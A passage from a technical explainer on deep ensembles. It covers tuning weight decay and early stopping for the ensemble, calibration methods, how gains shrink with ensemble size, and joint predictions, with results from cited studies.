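| Weight decay | Predictions | Average member loss | Ambiguity | Ensemble loss |
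|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 and 13 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Weak | 8 and 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Anyone who looks only at the members' average loss will choose strong decay, although the ensemble does much better with weak decay.

The errors of the weakly decayed members happened to fall on opposite sides of the truth here. Over many training runs, the benefit of averaging depends on how much of a member's error is random. Suppose strong decay gives a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2, and weak decay gives 1 and 8. A single network then has an expected loss of 6 with strong decay and 9 with weak decay. If the random parts are independent, averaging M members divides the variance by M. The two settings tie at 5 with two members, and with four members the loss is 3 with weak decay and 4.5 with strong decay. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this reasoning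 to every loss that has a bias-variance decomposition. In its version, the ensemble's expected loss is the noise plus the average bias plus the average variance, minus the expected ambiguity.

Members of a deep ensemble share their training data, however, so part of their variance is common to all of them and averaging cannot remove it. If half the variance in the example were shared, four members would have a loss of 5.25 with strong decay and 6 with weak decay, so strong decay would again be better. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, solved a model of linear networks exactly and found that large ensembles do best when their members are under-regularised and overfit. Their members trained on different subsets of the data, which leaves more variance for averaging to remove, so experiments must test how far the result applies to deep ensembles.

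With cross-entropy and averaged probabilities, the ambiguity is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the members give the correct label. It therefore depends on the label. For the three members that gave dog 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it is 0.096 if the photo shows a dog and 0.276 if it shows a cat. Tuning an ensemble on NLL therefore requires labelled validation data.

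### How large the gap is in practice

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, measured how much worse an ensemble performs when weight decay is tuned for single networks. They ran a grid search and chose the best value twice, once by the members' average validation NLL and once by the NLL of the averaged prediction. They call the resulting difference in the ensemble's test loss the *ensemble optimality gap*.

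The tasks were CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet of 2.7 million weights, NCI1 molecules with a graph network of 24,204 weights, Covertype forest types from map data with a fully connected network, and AG News articles with a recurrent text network. Each arrow in the table points from the ensemble with single-network tuning to the one with joint tuning.

| Task | M | Best decay | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
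| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.00075 → 0.00056 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| NCI1 | 4 | 0.0032 → 0.0027 | 19.22% → 18.47% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Covertype | 8 | 0.000056 → 0.000018 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| AG News | 8 | 0.000056 (no change) | 7.55% | 0.232 | 0.020 |

The best weight decay was lower for the ensemble than for a single network on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts, but the gains were small. On Covertype, error fell but ECE rose fourfold. The puzzling division by M in the Testbed's penalty would cut the best single-network value by a factor of four or eight, whereas the measured cuts were by factors of 1.3, 1.2, 3.2 and 1.

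The NCI1 results and the runs without weight decay illustrate both terms of the decomposition. Ambiguity here is the average member NLL minus the ensemble NLL.

| Weight decay on NCI1 | Average member NLL | Ambiguity | Ensemble NLL | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0032 | 0.480 | 0.037 | 0.443 | 19.22% |
| 0.0027 | 0.485 | 0.050 | 0.435 | 18.47% |
| 0 | 1.072 | 0.331 | 0.741 | 18.12% |

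The slightly weaker decay made the members a little worse but their disagreement rather more useful. Removing decay raised the ambiguity ninefold, but the members' loss rose by much more.

On NCI1, the weaker decay also lowered the average error of the individual networks from 20.10% to 19.28%, as large a drop as the ensemble's, so disagreement does not explain all of the improvement in accuracy. Single-network tuning had picked the stronger decay because it gave better probabilities, even though it was somewhat less accurate. Someone who cares only about accuracy might therefore get most of this gain by tuning single networks on accuracy instead of NLL.

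A badly chosen decay also hurts ensembles less than single networks. On AG News, removing weight decay raised the average network's error from 9.96% to 12.09%, but the ensemble's only from 7.55% to 7.77%. On Covertype, the ensemble without decay had an error of 3.11% and an NLL of 0.082, at least as good as either tuned version. CIFAR-10 is the exception, with an ensemble error of 6.64% without decay.

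### Stopping all the members together

Early stopping also limits overfitting, by halting training once the validation loss has not improved for a set number of passes through the data. Usually each member stops based on its own validation loss. In *joint early stopping*, all members stop at once, based on the NLL of their averaged prediction.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared individual and joint early stopping, using the Adam optimiser, no weight decay and a patience of ten passes. Joint stopping consistently gave the ensemble lower error and NLL. It improved calibration on three tasks and left it unchanged on NCI1. The members trained for longer because averaging cancels some of the overconfidence that makes a single network's validation loss start rising early.

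The longer training made the average member more accurate but generally worsened its NLL and calibration. If the members' NLL rises while the ensemble's falls, the ambiguity must have grown. Yet the entropy difference, the usual label-free measure of disagreement, fell on Covertype, rose on AG News and barely changed on the other two tasks, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training an ensemble.

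Joint stopping performed worse than tuned weight decay on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the data held out in both cases, the jointly stopped ensembles had an error of 6.83%, compared with 4.26% for the ensembles with tuned weight decay. The optimisers probably also contributed to this difference. On Covertype and AG News, the two approaches performed about equally well.

### Which examples to hold out

Joint tuning needs examples that no member has trained on, and holding them out shrinks the training set. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared three schemes. In the table, four members share a pool of 1,000 examples and each holds out 100.

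| Scheme | What each member holds out | Examples that no member trains on | What the modeller can evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The same 100 as every other member | 100 | The whole ensemble |
| Disjoint | Its own 100 | 0 | Single members only |
| Overlapping | 50 in common with each of two neighbours | 0 | Neighbouring pairs, on 50 examples each |

Their own proposal is to use overlapping holdouts. They reason that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from adding the second member, so a pair's loss can approximate the whole ensemble's loss.

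The disjoint scheme was consistently the worst for early stopping, so the ability to evaluate members jointly mattered more than the extra training data. The overlapping scheme helped when the holdout was large. When each member held out half of the NCI1 training data, the ensemble's error was 20.77% with a shared holdout and 18.86% with overlapping ones. With 1% of CIFAR-10 held out, the errors were nearly equal, at 4.08% and 4.10%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend a shared holdout where the data allow it. In their temperature experiments, holding out 1% to 5% usually worked best.

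A holdout can also be too small. Fitting a calibration temperature to 0.2% of CIFAR-10 (100 images) raised the ensemble's average NLL from 0.130 to 1.05, with enormous variation between runs. The problem disappeared at 1%.

Overlapping and disjoint holdouts carry a further risk in *BatchEnsemble*, which saves resources by sharing most weights between members. Each member rescales the shared weights with a few factors of its own. One member's validation images are another member's training images, so information can leak through the shared weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt saw signs of this when the factors started close to 1, with validation scores tracking training scores while test scores were far worse. Starting each factor at random as +1 or −1 fixed the problem. With overlapping holdouts, the test NLL was 0.259 with random signs and 0.456 with factors that started near 1. A standard deep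 ensemble with a shared holdout reached 0.221.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

The calibration temperature can also be fitted either to each member or to the whole ensemble. Fitting it to each member is a problem because averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence. Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if average confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. An ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members are on average must therefore be underconfident.

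Averaging does preserve a weaker form of calibration. If every member's average probability for each class matches that class's frequency in the data, so does the ensemble's. The ensemble can still be overconfident or underconfident in its top class.

Rahaman and Thiery compared the options in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. With ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100, they found:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
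|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The calibrated networks' average confidence is within 2.1 points of 70.8%, so their ensemble's average confidence can be at most about 73%, while its accuracy is 78.4%.

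Rahaman and Thiery's remedy, *pool-then-calibrate*, averages the probabilities first and then fits one temperature T to the result by minimising NLL on validation data:

p_c ← p_c^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

An averaged prediction of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat becomes 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of T = 0.5. In all the experiments the best T was below 1, so it sharpened the prediction. Using one shared temperature for all the members, chosen so that their average is calibrated, performed about as well as pool-then-calibrate, though it leaves each member slightly overconfident. Pooling first has the advantage that the temperature can never change the ensemble's predicted class.

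Fredsgaard and Schmidt got a similar but weaker result with a 5% shared holdout. The table gives the ensemble's ECE.

| Task | No scaling | One temperature per member | One joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Joint temperature scaling was never worse than scaling each member separately, but it beat no scaling on only two of the four tasks. It made results worse on NCI1, perhaps because 5% of that dataset is only 164 molecules. After joint early stopping, temperature scaling gave no consistent further benefit.

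The choice of validation score matters here too. Wu and Gales fitted their temperatures to minimise ECE. For one of their CIFAR-100 ensembles, scaling after averaging lowered ECE from 0.025 to 0.018 but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. They also tried six temperatures, one for each range of confidence. On a Wide ResNet ensemble, this gave an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.018 with a single temperature and 0.032 with none.

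### Calibrating the disagreement separately

A single temperature sharpens or softens every prediction, whatever the source of its uncertainty. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often the wrong correction. Weight decay, learning rate and batch size all affect how much members disagree, but people choose them without checking the disagreement, so there is no reason to expect it to be the right size. The paper says that too much regularisation usually makes an ensemble overestimate label noise and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

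Their method has two constants. The first, c₁, is an ordinary temperature for every member. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's logits f_m and the members' mean logits f̄:

p(x) = (1/M) Σ_m softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ f_m(x)] / c₁ )

Setting c₂ = 1 gives the shared temperature that Rahaman and Thiery tried, and setting c₂ = 0 gives logit averaging with a temperature. A grid search finds the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

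Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies two photos, and each member's output is summarised as the dog logit minus the cat logit. The members give 2.0 and 2.2 on a familiar photo and 0.1 and 4.1 on an unfamiliar one, so the mean is 2.1 for both. Setting c₂ = 2 with c₁ = 1 doubles each member's distance from the mean, which gives 1.9 and 2.3 on the familiar photo and −1.9 and 6.1 on the unfamiliar one. The ensemble's probability of dog stays at 0.89 on the familiar photo and falls from 0.75 to 0.56 on the unfamiliar one. Pool-then-calibrate cannot lower only the second probability, because its single temperature moves both towards 0.5 or both away from it.

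Heiss and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned language models of 17 million to 770 million weights, using six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. JUCAL lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most of the datasets, five members with JUCAL outperformed fifty members with pool-then-calibrate, using about a tenth of the computation for prediction. A greedy search had picked the members from a large pool of different models, so these were not plain deep ensembles, and the calibration sets were rather large. With a few hundred validation examples, two constants may be harder to fit than one.

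### Giving members different settings

All these methods assume one weight decay for every member. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, drop that assumption. (Wenzel also led the cold posterior study.) They build a *hyper-deep ensemble* of M members as follows:

1. Train 50 to 100 networks with randomly chosen settings.
2. Build an ensemble greedily, adding at each step the network that most improves the ensemble's validation score. The same network may enter more than once.
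3. Retrain each distinct setting in that ensemble from M new random starting points.
4. Run the greedy selection again on the retrained networks.

The settings in the ResNet experiments were six L2 penalties, one for each block of the network, and the strength of *label smoothing*, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty in the correct label. In Bayesian terms, combining networks trained with different penalties treats the width of the prior as unknown, but the greedy search weights the candidates by validation score, not by Bayes' rule.

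For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, four members sharing one setting reached 72.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.971. The hyper-deep ensemble reached 74.2% and an NLL of 0.925, and its members disagreed more. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (an NLL of 0.192 against 0.193) and with a larger network on CIFAR-100 (0.652 against 0.661).

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from mixing settings. The plain ensemble used the setting that was best for a single network, while the greedy search optimised the ensemble's validation score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from closing the optimality gap, which a single setting tuned for the ensemble might also have closed.

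### What each choice costs

Training dominates the cost. For an ensemble of four and a search over 100 settings, as in the ResNet experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, the number of training runs is:

| Procedure | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Find the best setting for one network, then train four members | 104 |
| The same, then train full ensembles at two weaker decays | 112 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | up to 116 |
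| Train a full ensemble at every setting | 400 |

The hyper-deep ensemble adds relatively little training in this comparison only because the search is already so large. A search over weight decay alone may need only ten values, in which case a plain ensemble takes 14 runs and full joint tuning takes 40. Wenzel and colleagues also propose a version that learns its settings within one training run and shares most weights between members. It takes about twice as long per pass as BatchEnsemble (2.16 minutes against 1.10 on CIFAR-100), and on ResNet-20 its NLL was 1.152, much worse than the 0.971 of separately trained members.

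Joint early stopping needs no additional runs, although the members train for longer. They must also train in step, which is easy on one device, but on separate machines they have to exchange validation predictions after every pass. Fitting a temperature or the two JUCAL constants uses predictions that already exist. This took Heiss and colleagues a few minutes on ordinary processors, whereas fine-tuning the models took 3,800 GPU hours.

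Because joint weight decay tuning brings only small gains, Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest an approach similar to the 112-run compromise, starting from the best single-network value and trying slightly lower ones on the full ensemble. They did not test very large models, for which training even a few additional ensembles may take too much compute.

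## How much does each additional network help?

Each new member must be trained in full and evaluated for every prediction. Later members help less than earlier ones, and for squared error a short calculation shows exactly how fast the benefit shrinks.

### Variance divided by M

Fix the training data and one input, and let only the random seed vary. Heiss and colleagues note that the members are then independent. They would not be if the dataset also counted as random, because they all train on it. Write each member's prediction as f_∞ + e_m, where f_∞ is the average prediction over all possible seeds and e_m is the member's own deviation, with mean zero and variance v. Averaging M members leaves f_∞ unchanged and divides the variance of the deviation by M. If the label is y, the ensemble's expected squared error is

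E[(f_∞ − y)²] + v/M

The first term is the error of an infinitely large ensemble. It contains the label noise and every error that all members share, so adding networks cannot reduce it. Suppose it is 4 and v is 5:

| M | Expected squared error | Variance part removed | Gain from the last member added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 6.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 90% | 0.056 |
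| 100 | 4.05 | 99% | 0.0005 |

Doubling the ensemble size halves the variance part. Going from 10 to 100 members reduces it by 0.45, less than a fifth of the reduction from adding the second member.

Averaging networks cannot remove the variation that comes from their shared training sample. On CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates found this variation to be only 11% as large as the variation from the random seed. The ratio rose to 22% with 25% of the training images and 21% with 5% (2,500 images), so most of the random variation still came from the seed.

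Adding networks may help little when they share the same errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that imitate a slow physical simulation of a car's bumper beam in a crash. Nine of the ten had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50% and agreed closely with one another. At one point on the beam they were all wrong in the same direction, and the true motion stayed within two standard deviations of their average for only 5% of the crash. Adding ninety more such networks would have given almost the same result.

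### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that an ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members. When the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, this follows from Jensen's inequality: the value of a *convex* function at an average is never more than the average of its values. The function −log p is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. If two members assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct label, their NLLs are 0.22 and 1.61, an average of 0.92. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.69.

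The argument extends to adding one more member. An ensemble of six is the average of the six ensembles of five that each leave out one member, so its loss is at most their average loss. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves the general result that, for any convex loss, the expected loss never rises with M if the members are interchangeable, as networks that differ only by seed are.

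Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that the ensemble beats its best member. In the example, the first member alone scores 0.22, far better than the ensemble's 0.69. If that member did better than the ensemble on most inputs, using it alone would be the better choice. But members of a deep ensemble usually have similar overall quality and make partly different mistakes, so the ensemble tends to beat even the best of them. *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (2025) found that the ensemble beat the best individual model on all three of its physics datasets.

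McAfee and Barnes found an exception in their El Niño forecasts. Each ensemble of 100 networks beat all its members when scores were averaged over all forecast lengths. But for forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensembles had a worse NLL and Brier score than their best member, despite being more accurate. Averaging had made well-calibrated forecasts underconfident, and fitting a temperature to the averaged forecast largely fixed this. The problem came partly from training each network on all 24 forecast lengths at once. When McAfee and Barnes trained separate networks for each length, the ensembles beat their best members on NLL.

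Accuracy is not a convex loss, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it. Suppose the networks give the correct one of two classes an average probability of 0.45 on some photo, and a single network is right 40% of the time. As M grows, the averaged probability settles at 0.45, so the ensemble becomes almost always wrong. On a photo where the average is 0.55, it becomes almost always right. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* proves this pattern for large ensembles in general, so accuracy on a whole test set rises with M only if the gains on the second kind of photo exceed the losses on the first.

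### The Testbed sweep

The theory gives the rate of improvement but not its size. Osband and colleagues measured both on the Neural Testbed, with ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members. Larger ensembles did better, but beyond ten members the differences were within the margin of error.

That result is weak evidence that ten members are enough elsewhere. The Testbed's networks are small, its data are synthetic, and the members have the same architecture as the network that produced the labels. Ensembling barely helped under these conditions. The tuned ensemble had a loss of 0.128 on single inputs, against 0.129 for one tuned network, and 1.356 against 1.367 for joint predictions on ten inputs.

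Osband and colleagues chose their settings using a score that adds the first loss to a tenth of the second. The ensemble's whole advantage on that score was less than 1%. If the gain follows the 1/M rule, only a tenth of that advantage remains to be gained after ten members, which is too little to detect with ten random problems per setting. The sweep therefore cannot distinguish a true ceiling from slow continued improvement. It also doesn't show whether ten members are enough for marginal predictions or for joint predictions separately, because the score combines the two.

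### Power laws for the negative log-likelihood

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived the counterpart of the variance argument for NLL. Take one test example, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance, over random seeds, of the probability that a network gives the correct label. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives the expected NLL of an ensemble of M members:

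−log μ + σ² / (2μ²M) + terms of order 1/M²

The first term is again the limit for an infinitely large ensemble, and the second is the increase from using only M members. If μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.2, the limit is 0.511 and the second term is about 0.056/M, or 0.011 with five members and 0.006 with ten. The derivation assumes that the members are independent and that no member gives the correct label a probability of essentially zero.

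The 1/M term dominates only when M is large, so Lobacheva and colleagues fitted a more flexible *power law* to measured values:

NLL(M) = c + b·M^a

Here c is the NLL approached as M grows, b is the total gain available from ensembling, and a is a negative exponent that sets how quickly the NLL approaches c. According to the theory, a approaches −1. They trained VGG and WideResNet image classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with at least 64 VGG networks or 12 WideResNets of each size, and averaged the NLL over many ensembles drawn from each pool. The power law fitted closely over the whole range of M, but the exponents were usually somewhat above −1.

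For a standard VGG on CIFAR-100, the exponent was −0.83 for the raw NLL and −0.74 for the calibrated NLL (the NLL after fitting a calibration temperature). The table shows the share of the total gain that each exponent implies.

| M | Theory (a = −1) | Raw NLL (a = −0.83) | Calibrated NLL (a = −0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 92% | 89% |
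| 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Calibration changes the size of the gain much more than how quickly it accrues as networks are added. The total gain b was 0.83 for the raw NLL but only 0.31 for the calibrated NLL, while the limits were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. The fitted NLL of a single network was therefore 1.64 before calibration and 1.11 after it. Nearly two thirds of the apparent benefit of ensembling these networks came from correcting their overconfidence, which fitting a single temperature could also do without any extra training.

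These fits apply one shared temperature to every member before averaging. If the temperature is applied to the averaged prediction instead, the NLL at some fixed temperatures rises as the ensemble grows, and for small networks trained without regularisation, even the NLL at the best temperature can depart from a power law. The two calibration methods gave similar scores in practice, so the choice matters mainly when extrapolating the curve.

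Lobacheva and colleagues also tested such extrapolation. They trained six networks, measured the calibrated NLL of ensembles of one to four, fitted the power law, and predicted the NLL of much larger ensembles. The errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than the NLL, so roughly 0.01 to 0.08 when the NLL is about 0.8. That is accurate enough to estimate the approximate NLL of a large ensemble, but often too coarse for deciding whether to go from 10 members to 100, which lowers the NLL by only 0.046 according to the calibrated VGG fit.

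### Counting in equivalent networks

Other ways of producing several networks take less compute to train, and their value is easier to judge as an equivalent number of independently trained networks. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) defined the *deep ensemble equivalent* score as the size of the smallest deep ensemble whose average calibrated log-likelihood is at least as good as that of the method under test, with linear interpolation giving fractional sizes. To calibrate every method fairly, they fitted a temperature on one half of the test set and scored the other half, then swapped the halves, and repeated this for five random splits.

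The reference curves needed many networks: 128 for each architecture on each CIFAR dataset and 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The ImageNet results were:

| M | Error | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.79% | 0.935 |
| 5 | 21.19% | 0.823 |
| 10 | 20.90% | 0.805 |
| 50 | 20.63% | 0.788 |

A power law with an exponent of −0.82 and a limit of 0.782 passes through all four NLL values, so the pattern from the CIFAR experiments holds on a much larger dataset. The Inception results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues are closer to the theoretical exponent of −1. Extrapolating from their NLLs for one and five networks with the 1/M rule gives 0.790 for ten networks, and they measured 0.789.

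The next table gives the scores of several methods that need less compute than deep ensembles. Snapshot ensembles and fast geometric ensembles save networks at intervals during one training run while the learning rate rises and falls. Cyclical Langevin sampling is similar but adds random noise to the training steps. A dash means that Ashukha and colleagues did not test the method on that dataset.

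| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50, 50 samples | CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 4.2 | 20.0 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | – | 18.8 |
| Fast geometric ensembles | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | – | 6.0 |
| Variational inference | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 1.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.0 | 1.1 |

On ImageNet, fifty samples from variational inference performed little better than a single ordinary network. Methods that stay near one solution soon stop improving much as networks are added, which agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that such networks vary little. On the CIFAR datasets, snapshot methods needed two to five times fewer passes through the training data than a deep ensemble of equal quality, but prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation.

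High scores need careful interpretation because the deep ensemble's curve is almost flat at large ensemble sizes. On the fitted ImageNet curve, lowering the NLL from 0.790 to 0.788 raises the score by about 15 networks, whereas the first four additional networks lower the NLL by 0.112. The score also depends on how well the reference networks are trained. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspected that the independent networks had not trained for long enough.

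They also found that averaging one ResNet-50's predictions over 50 random crops and reflections of each test image gave a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as averaging ten networks' predictions on only the centre of each image. The single network needs five times as many forward passes for prediction, but only one training run instead of ten.

### Measurements on current networks

Researchers in several sciences have recently checked how many members their ensembles need. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) covers soil mapping. *How and why does deep ensemble coupled with transfer learning increase performance* (2026) covers the diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) covers the classification of sleep stages. The reaction–diffusion result below comes from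 *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs*, and the El Niño result comes from McAfee and Barnes. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested TabICLv2, a network pretrained to make predictions on new tables of data, on 170 classification and 85 regression datasets.

| Task | Largest M | What happened as M grew |
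|---|---|---|
| El Niño forecasts | 100 | Skill levelled off at about 10 to 20 |
| Soil mapping | 64 | Gains levelled off after about 16 |
| Bipolar disorder | 40 | Gain in AUROC of 2.38% with 10 and 2.85% with 40 |
| Reaction–diffusion simulation | 16 | Error fell 28% from 2 to 8, then little |
| Sleep stages | 15 | Diminishing gains beyond about 10 |
| TabICLv2 on tables | 8 | Four members gave about 85% of the gain from eight |

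Most of these plateaus are smooth power-law curves that look flat when plotted. The TabICLv2 result matches the 1/M rule almost exactly, since four members should give 0.75/0.875, or 86%, of the gain from eight. The bipolar result improved more slowly. Ten members gave 84% of the gain from forty, compared with 92% under the rule, so performance still improved after the reported plateau at ten. An exact match would be surprising, because the rule was derived for squared error and AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank the patients.

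Studies of this kind usually train one pool of networks and draw many smaller ensembles from it. That gives a fair estimate of the average score at each size, but it understates how much the results vary between ensembles, because the ensembles overlap. Two random choices of 15 networks from the sleep study's pool of 20 share about 11 members on average. A pool of eight contains only one ensemble of eight, so the measured variation at that size is zero.

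Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of language models with 300 million weights each. As the number of networks M grew, the ensemble's loss approached a limit, and the gap to that limit shrank at a rate close to 1/M. The limit was 3.34 when every member used the settings that were best for a single network. It fell to 3.27 when they chose the settings to minimize the limit, which meant more passes through the data and less weight decay. By their fitted curves, a single network with the original settings has a loss of about 3.60, so an ensemble of four is still about 0.065 above its limit. Retuning therefore lowered the limit by roughly as much as adding every member after the fourth would lower the loss. The ranking of the settings also changed with M.

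Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, asked how the gain from ensembling changes as the networks grow. Many of their 72 comparisons of public language models used only two members. To compare ensembles of different sizes, they multiplied each measured gain by M/(M − 1), which estimates the gain of an infinitely large ensemble under the 1/M rule. They note that this correction is approximate because the members were not always independent runs of the same training recipe.

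With ten times as many weights, the corrected gain fell by only 24% to 37%, depending on the model family. The error that the ensembles could not remove fell faster, by 42% to 53%, although this figure depends on an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach. Extra members therefore reduce the loss by less in larger models, but they remove a larger share of the error above that lowest loss.

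Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested a way to create members with less computation. They partly trained one network, then continued training several copies of it, each with the data in a different order. The later the copies branched, the less they disagreed, so each one adds less to the ensemble than an independently trained network would.

### Choosing the ensemble size

A few trained networks are enough for a rough decision. Suppose that single networks have an average calibrated NLL of 0.500 on held-out data and that pairs of them average 0.470. Four networks already give six pairs to average over. Under the 1/M rule, a pair obtains half the possible gain, so the total gain is 0.060. With the slower exponent of −0.74 it obtains 40%, and the total is 0.075. The two assumptions then bracket the value of adding more:

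| Change in M | Gain with a = −1 | Gain with a = −0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

Five members are a sensible default when training takes a lot of compute, and ten when there is enough compute to train them. Ten to twenty are reasonable where a small improvement in the forecast is valuable, as in the scientific tasks above. If only the average prediction matters, going from ten members to 100 rarely improves it enough to justify ninety more training runs.

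Fitting a temperature and retuning the weight decay for the ensemble should come before adding networks, because they take less compute and each can help more than doubling the ensemble. On most of the text datasets of Heiss and colleagues, five members with better calibration beat fifty. If prediction takes most of the compute, training a single network to imitate the ensemble keeps much of the gain. Kim and colleagues did this with eight language models and retained 83% of the improvement in a network the size of one member.

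Estimating the disagreement between members takes more networks than estimating their average. With M members, the variance around their mean is on average (M − 1)/M of its true value, or 80% with five, which is easy to correct. The random error of that estimate is harder to reduce. If the members' predictions on an input follow a Gaussian, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 14% with 100. Ranking individual inputs by disagreement can therefore justify training dozens of networks, even after the NLL has levelled off. An ensemble large enough for marginal predictions may also be too small for joint ones.

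## Can an ensemble tell missing data from noisy labels?

A fair coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails should both get a forecast of 50% heads on the first flip, but for different reasons. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, so seeing more flips would not reduce it. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, and one flip removes it by showing which kind of trick coin it is.

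A *marginal prediction* covers the label of one input, so it is the same for both coins. A *joint prediction* covers several labels together and can differ. A forecaster who treats flips as independent gives every sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1,024. A forecaster who holds both hypotheses about the trick coin gives ten heads and ten tails a probability of 0.5 each. The *joint log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence:

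| Forecaster | Loss on ten flips of the trick coin | Loss on ten flips of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Treats flips as independent | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Expects all heads or all tails | 0.69 | Infinite, unless all ten flips match |

The independent forecaster loses 0.69 on every flip. The other forecaster loses 0.69 on the first flip of the trick coin and nothing afterwards, because that flip shows how the coin will always land. Osband and colleagues use these two coins to motivate the Neural Testbed.

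### Joint predictions from an ensemble

An ensemble gives a joint prediction for k inputs if each member multiplies its own probabilities and the ensemble then averages the products:

p(y₁, …, y_k | x₁, …, x_k) = (1/M) Σ_m Π_i p(y_i | x_i, w_m)

Averaging first and then multiplying would give the independent forecaster's prediction. A single network always gives that prediction, because it has nothing to average over.

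Suppose two people label the same photo. If every member gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, the chance that both people write "dog" is 0.25, and seeing the first label leaves the predicted probability that the second is "dog" at 0.5. If half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the chance that both write "dog" is 0.49, and seeing one "dog" label raises the predicted probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.98.

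An ensemble can therefore separate missing data from noisy labels, but only if its members disagree where data are missing. The members of plain ensembles often don't disagree enough when the training set is small. On Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions and clean labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a plain ensemble trained on little data scored close to always giving each class a probability of 0.5. Weight decay probably explains much of this, since with few examples it keeps every member's logits near zero. The members then all predict 0.5, so the ensemble wrongly gives the trick coin the same joint prediction as the fair coin.

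### Scores on the Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues scored seven methods on single inputs and on ten random inputs at a time. The loss is the KL divergence from the probabilities that generated the labels to the predicted ones. Even exact Bayesian inference would have a loss above zero, because the training data do not fully determine the generating network.

| Method | Marginal loss | Joint loss, ten inputs | Joint ÷ marginal |
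|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 10.6 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | 10.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | 10.5 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 | 10.7 |
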